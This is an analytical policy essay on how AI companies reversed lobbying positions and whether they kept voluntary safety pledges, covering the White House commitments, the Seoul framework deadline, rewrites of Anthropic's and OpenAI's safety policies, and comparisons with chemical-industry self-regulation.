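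The companies that left changed their lobbying less than their statements. BP set itself an emissions target and traded permits internally, but both BP and Shell stayed in the American Petroleum Institute, which kept opposing binding cuts. General Motors and DaimlerChrysler joined a lawsuit in 2004 to block California's limits on greenhouse gases from cars. BP joined a business coalition for a US emissions cap in 2007 and left it in 2010, while the Senate was still working on a bill. In 2018, BP spent about $13 million to defeat a carbon fee in Washington State, saying it favored a carbon price but not that one.

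InfluenceMap, which tracks corporate climate lobbying and wants more climate action, estimated in 2019 that BP and Shell each spent more than ExxonMobil on lobbying to delay or weaken climate policy. Such estimates depend on how researchers divide up staff time and association dues. Even so, companies could leave a coalition that denied a problem without committing to support any particular solution.

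### What set off the reversals

Companies lost little by leaving the Global Climate Coalition. Its 1997 budget was about $1.7 million, and members had other associations to speak for them. Most of the AI companies that reversed their positions also lost little by doing so. The intervals below run from the earlier position to the later one, except for the coalition, where they run from the UN panel's finding in December 1995.

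| Reversal | Interval | Likely trigger | Cost of reversing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, from licensing to a voluntary framework | 22 months | New administration, state bills | Some criticism |
| OpenAI, from preemption to matching state laws | 14 months | Congress rejects preemption | Lobbying in more places |
| OpenAI, from voluntary to mandatory federal rules | 15 months | State laws, planned federal testing, better models | Little unless Congress acts |
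| OpenAI, from opposing SB 53 to toughening it | 12 months | The Hugging Face incident | Harder to drop expensive monitoring |
| OpenAI, from liability shield to audits in Illinois | Weeks | Criticism from staff and the public | Yearly audits, and a shield that was unlikely to pass |
| Brockman's second donation | About 4 months | Criticism from staff | None, as he kept $25 million |
| Leading the Future on state laws | Under a year | Its donors' views diverge | Friction with Andreessen Horowitz |
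| Executives who had backed deregulation | 17 months | Federal vetting | Risk of angering the White House |
| BP leaves the climate coalition | 1 to 2 years | Scientific evidence, expected European law | Small |
| Shell leaves | 28 months | Kyoto | Small |
| Ford, DaimlerChrysler and General Motors leave | About 4 years | A new chairman, then rivals' exits | Small |

In about half of these cases, the most likely trigger was a change in the law or in what companies expected from it. Evidence of danger clearly mattered once, after the Hugging Face incident, when OpenAI was also facing lawsuits and an investigation. Rivals' choices mattered most for the carmakers. Market pressure hardly appears as a trigger, but companies rarely announce that they have changed their principles to protect their sales. OpenAI's 2025 request for relief came soon after China's DeepSeek had shown that it could compete.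 The table omits Meta's move from refusing the EU code to drafting the White House accord because Meta may never have changed its mind about who should enforce its promises.

### How famous cases bias the answer

These cases are in the table because journalists or historians noticed them, which makes legal triggers look more important than they may be. If significant legal news about AI arrives in roughly nine months out of ten, as it seemed to in 2026, then about nine in ten reversals would happen in a month with legal news even if companies reversed at random. To find out whether the news mattered, researchers would also need to count the companies that faced the same news and didn't change their positions.

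Reversals toward stricter rules probably also get more attention, because companies publish them. Without a leaked Slack message, people outside OpenAI would not have learned of Brockman's decision for months, if ever. A company that quietly stops supporting a safety bill may leave no trace. The Global Climate Coalition is famous partly because it collapsed, whereas the US Chamber of Commerce survived the departures of 2009.

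The evidence that the 2026 vetting caused reversals looks weaker if we start with the companies it affected instead of those that reversed. It affected Anthropic and OpenAI most, but Anthropic had backed mandatory rules since at least 2025, and OpenAI published its blueprint ten days before the government acted against Anthropic. OpenAI may have expected the vetting, since the White House had postponed a nearly identical draft of the executive order in late May. The executives who most clearly changed their minds spoke to Politico anonymously, so nobody can check whether they have since changed their lobbying.

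## Have voluntary commitments been kept?

AI companies rarely announce that they have stopped keeping a safety pledge, so researchers have had to turn the pledges into checklists and look for evidence that the companies did what they promised.

### The White House commitments

Sixteen companies made eight commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, guard model weights against theft and help people recognize AI-generated images. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024.

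*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the commitments into 30 items, each copied from the original wording. For example, one commitment became four items, on empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. A company got a point for an item if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the item described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest.

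The average company earned 16 of the 30 points, or 53 percent. OpenAI scored 83 percent, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

| Promise | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Report what models can do | 100% |
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Share safety information with other companies | 56% |
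| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |
| Share safety information with governments | 13% |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0% |

The score for labeling is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models got those points automatically. The eight companies that make such models averaged 84 percent. For weight protection, the study's abstract gives 17 percent and its results section gives 22.9 percent, but only the 17 percent figure fits the scores it reports for individual companies.

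Companies did best on public reporting, which also helps them sell, since a developer has to tell customers what its model can do. The results on protecting model weights are harder to interpret. Developers of closed models have a strong selfish reason to prevent theft, so it seems unlikely that eleven of the sixteen companies did nothing. More likely, several kept their security arrangements private. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies disclosed, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish what they did.

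The scoring could also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse material. Companies could also earn points for things they were already doing in 2022, and the study has no measurements from before the pledge, so it can't show that signing changed their behavior.

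The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 percent. The two extra months can't explain much of this gap, because both groups had more than 15 months before the cutoff. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments suited the first group's businesses better. Inflection AI, the one weak performer in that group, supports this explanation. It scored 37 percent, and Microsoft had hired away most of its staff in early 2024. The other six all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an association that large developers set up to work on safety. The ten companies outside the forum averaged 41 percent. Being a large developer with a safety staff therefore explains the scores about as well as signing early does.

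The commitments were to last until regulations covered the same issues, and no federal law does so yet. State laws cover some of those issues, but the commitments don't specify whether a state law counts. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI but not the commitments, so they presumably still apply. However, the White House never set up a way to check whether companies were keeping them.

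One case from after the cutoff shows how a signer can drift from a commitment without clearly breaking it. The companies had promised to publish safety reports on significant new models, but the commitment didn't specify when a report was due. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's safety information about three weeks later. It explained the delay by saying that the first version was experimental.

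### The Seoul deadline

Four developers agreed at a British summit in November 2023 to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

The next month in Seoul, sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were more precise. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which France held on February 10 and 11, 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. According to AGORA's copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if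 they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed. The South Korean company Naver published one that summer. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs between February 3 and February 10, nearly nine months after signing. xAI had posted only a draft by the summit. It promised a final version within three months but took about six.

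That left six of the original sixteen companies with nothing that met the promise. Of the four that signed later, Nvidia and the coding startup Magic published frameworks, but China's 01.AI and MiniMax did not. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve frameworks in March 2025, including xAI's draft.

The count was still twelve in December. The holdouts by then were 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. The deadline evidently mattered to the companies that rushed to meet it, but nobody had threatened the others with any consequence for missing it, and none of them published a framework for at least nine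 months afterward.

A company could meet the deadline with a weak document. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that copied the best practice of every other company would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. The researchers accept that a young industry will do badly against such standards. Their more serious criticism is that the frameworks are often too vague for outsiders to "determine whether commitments have been kept".

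The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, published the most recent broad assessment, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). It grades companies on safety overall, not on whether they kept their Seoul promises. Anthropic came first, and OpenAI led on risk assessment. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek failed. xAI had published a framework, Mistral had signed in Seoul but had published none by the end of 2025, and DeepSeek never signed. Publishing a framework therefore doesn't guarantee that a company does well on safety overall.

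### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

Companies can also avoid breaking a commitment by changing it first. The Seoul text allows this, as long as they publish their reasons. Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023.

The first version defined safety levels, each with its own precautions. If Anthropic's models advanced faster than its precautions, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the words quoted by PC Gamer. Later versions changed the details, and the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records most of them:

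- October 2024: Anthropic lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. It had just disclosed that it finished one set of evaluations three days late. It said that the shorter interval had forced staff to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones.
- March 2025: It dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below.
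- May 14, 2025: It decided that its third safety level didn't have to protect model weights from sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that level.
- February 2026: It dropped the promise to pause regardless of what its competitors do.

Anthropic gave a plausible reason for the May 2025 change. It was worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft by an employee. But Anthropic relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it, so it looks much like a company that couldn't meet it.

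The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It calls the second list recommendations and writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its promises to delay a model that could automate AI research now depend on its competitors:

| Situation | Policy of 2023 | Policy of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause if precautions aren't ready | Delay until there is a strong case that the risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
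| All close competitors have strong precautions | Pause if precautions aren't ready | Delay until Anthropic's precautions are at least as good |
| A close competitor has weak precautions | Pause if precautions aren't ready | No promise to delay |

A promise would require the greatest sacrifice in the third situation. That situation is also probably the most likely, given how close the leading companies are and how badly some of them score on safety. Anthropic added in April that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but this does not commit it to pausing.

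Anthropic's explanation is that it feared acting alone. If one developer paused while others went ahead, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It admitted that this had not yet happened. It also told Business Insider that it was responding to "heightened competition" and a lack of regulation, as Firstpost reported. A company worried only about its sales could give the same explanation, but it would have had little reason to add new duties, as Anthropic did. Anthropic must now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and pay for an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed its own procedures. If it justifies a risky decision mainly by pointing to other developers' models, its board and its independent trust must both approve.

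Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Anthropic could answer that it had always called the policy a living document, and that a footnote in the October 2024 version reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. But most readers had taken the promise to pause as unconditional, and Anthropic itself now describes the old policy as one that applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

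The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop models whose risks stay above the thresholds, which makes no exception for when competitors are careless. Anthropic could argue that it has only moved its thresholds, since the Seoul text lets companies consider "other relevant risk factors" when setting them. If that argument holds, a signatory can never break the promise, because it can move its thresholds instead.

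### OpenAI's clause about rivals, and its first real test

OpenAI had made a similar change ten months earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's 2023 framework did not allow the release of a model that presented more than a "medium risk". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed that category and allowed the release of a model with "High" capabilities once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

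This isn't clearly looser, because the old limit also applied to a model's risk after safeguards. The new clause about competitors is looser, because OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if it confirms what the other developer did, judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change and stays more protective than that developer.

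The last condition is supposed to prevent a race to the bottom, but it ties the limit to the least careful competitor. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a competitor releases a similar model with safeguards rated 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective. If other companies with the same clause did the same, the industry's safeguards would end up close to those of its weakest member. The condition about overall risk might stop this, but each company would judge the effect of its own decision. A new release adds little risk if dangerous models are already available, so the condition becomes easier to meet as more companies lower their safeguards.

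Fortune found experts divided about the new framework, with some praising OpenAI for publishing it at all. Mowshowitz was more critical in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, warning that OpenAI's list of changes was incomplete. There is no public sign that OpenAI has used the clause about competitors, and using it without disclosing it would break the framework's rules.

The same framework contained a strict rule that did get tested. If a model reached "Critical" capability, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company was pausing work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, while work that met them continued.

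OpenAI had already stopped one stage of training on its newest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. It held back its largest planned training run until August 28. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra was Critical and concluded that the safeguards were good enough for release.

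Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads "halt". On a strict reading, all work on Astra should have stopped on August 7. OpenAI could answer that it hadn't yet confirmed the rating, and that it had stopped the work its new safeguards didn't cover. That reading is reasonable, but OpenAI decided for itself when the model became Critical, what the safeguards had to achieve and when they had achieved it. In 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but on August 18 it was still planning the update.

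The people who do this work may also have changed. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this. If the report is right, OpenAI did so shortly before the framework's hardest case.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

None of these pledges is much more than three years old, but the chemical industry has a longer record. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. A few years later, the main US chemical association required its members to adopt Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, plant safety, transport and other matters. At first, members graded their own progress, nobody from outside checked it, and the association did not punish members that fell behind.

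In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the program's members cleaned up their plants faster than other companies did. They tracked US chemical plants from 1987 to 1996 using the toxic emissions reports required by federal law, and gave more weight to more harmful chemicals. Because big plants emit more, they compared each plant's reported emissions with the amount predicted from its size and industry.

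Companies that joined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary environmental and safety program, tended to pollute more than others in the same line of business. King and Lenox found no evidence that the program sped up their improvement, and some of their estimates showed members improving more slowly than nonmembers. Emissions were falling across the industry, so a member could truthfully report progress while improving more slowly than companies that had made no commitment.

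Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a harsher conclusion in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). They studied about 3,000 plants between 1988 and 2001 and tried to correct for dirtier companies being more likely to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of progress. Such corrections are never perfect, but neither of the two studies, which used different methods, found the benefit the program advertised.

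In a companion study, the same researchers found that Responsible Care made accidents about 69 percent less likely. The program had no outside checks in either case. The results probably differ because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while legal pollution mostly harms neighbors. AI companies may likewise work hard to prevent failures that would damage their own systems and neglect dangers that would fall mainly on other people.

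In the 2000s, the association began requiring members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. The effect of that change is harder to measure because members had to comply at around the same time, leaving few uncertified members for comparison. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, also uses outside auditors. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found that US plants certified under ISO 14001 cut their emissions faster than similar uncertified plants. However, the plants that sought certification may already have been planning to cut emissions.

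An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat avoided that problem. Industrial plants there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported that dirty plants were within the legal limits. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to change the rules for a randomly chosen group of plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). For these plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

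### Which promises do companies keep?

The strongest evidence here for any single feature of a commitment comes from the Gujarat experiment, which supports using outside auditors whom the company neither chooses nor pays. The regulator could also punish the plants, so the result may not carry over to pledges without penalties. AI companies have partly adopted such checks. Anthropic bars its outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company, and its trust must approve them, but Anthropic still selects them. About nine weeks after Sam Altman promised to admit evaluators, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work on site, so OpenAI has at least started to keep that promise. Under the White House accord, each company will hire its own auditor, which is closer to the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

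Deadlines get companies to publish documents, as the rush before the French summit shows. But they do less to improve the quality of those documents, and companies tend to accept deadlines for tasks they can easily finish. Writing a framework takes a few employees a few months, whereas stopping a training run can cost far more. Every Seoul signer accepted a date for writing a framework, but none could name a date for stopping a training run because nobody knew when a model would reach a threshold.

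Companies kept the promises that required little of them in nearly every case. Examples include the perfect score for reporting capabilities and the three companies that already had a framework when they promised to write one. The effect of low effort is hard to separate from that of other features, because easy promises also tend to be precise, easy to date and easy to prove in public. One study covered sixteen companies and another covered twenty, many of them the same, which is too few for any statistical method to isolate the effect of each feature.

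A precise promise makes a violation visible. Outsiders know that Anthropic was three days late with its evaluations because it had set a three-month limit. But a company may respond by rewriting the promise, as Anthropic did with several of its most specific ones. Counting how many commitments remain in force would make vague ones look better kept, because a promise that requires nothing in particular can stay unchanged for years.

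Penalties have the least evidence, since AI companies' pledges carried none. California's SB 53 now lets the state fine large developers that don't follow their own published frameworks. The maximum of $1 million per violation is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue, so the publicity and the investigation would probably hurt more than the fine. Companies can also limit which commitments are subject to fines by putting legal requirements in separate documents, as Anthropic does. OpenAI (2026) likewise published a Frontier Governance Framework for legal requirements and left "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements" in its older framework. Regulators may therefore be able to enforce only the more modest promises.
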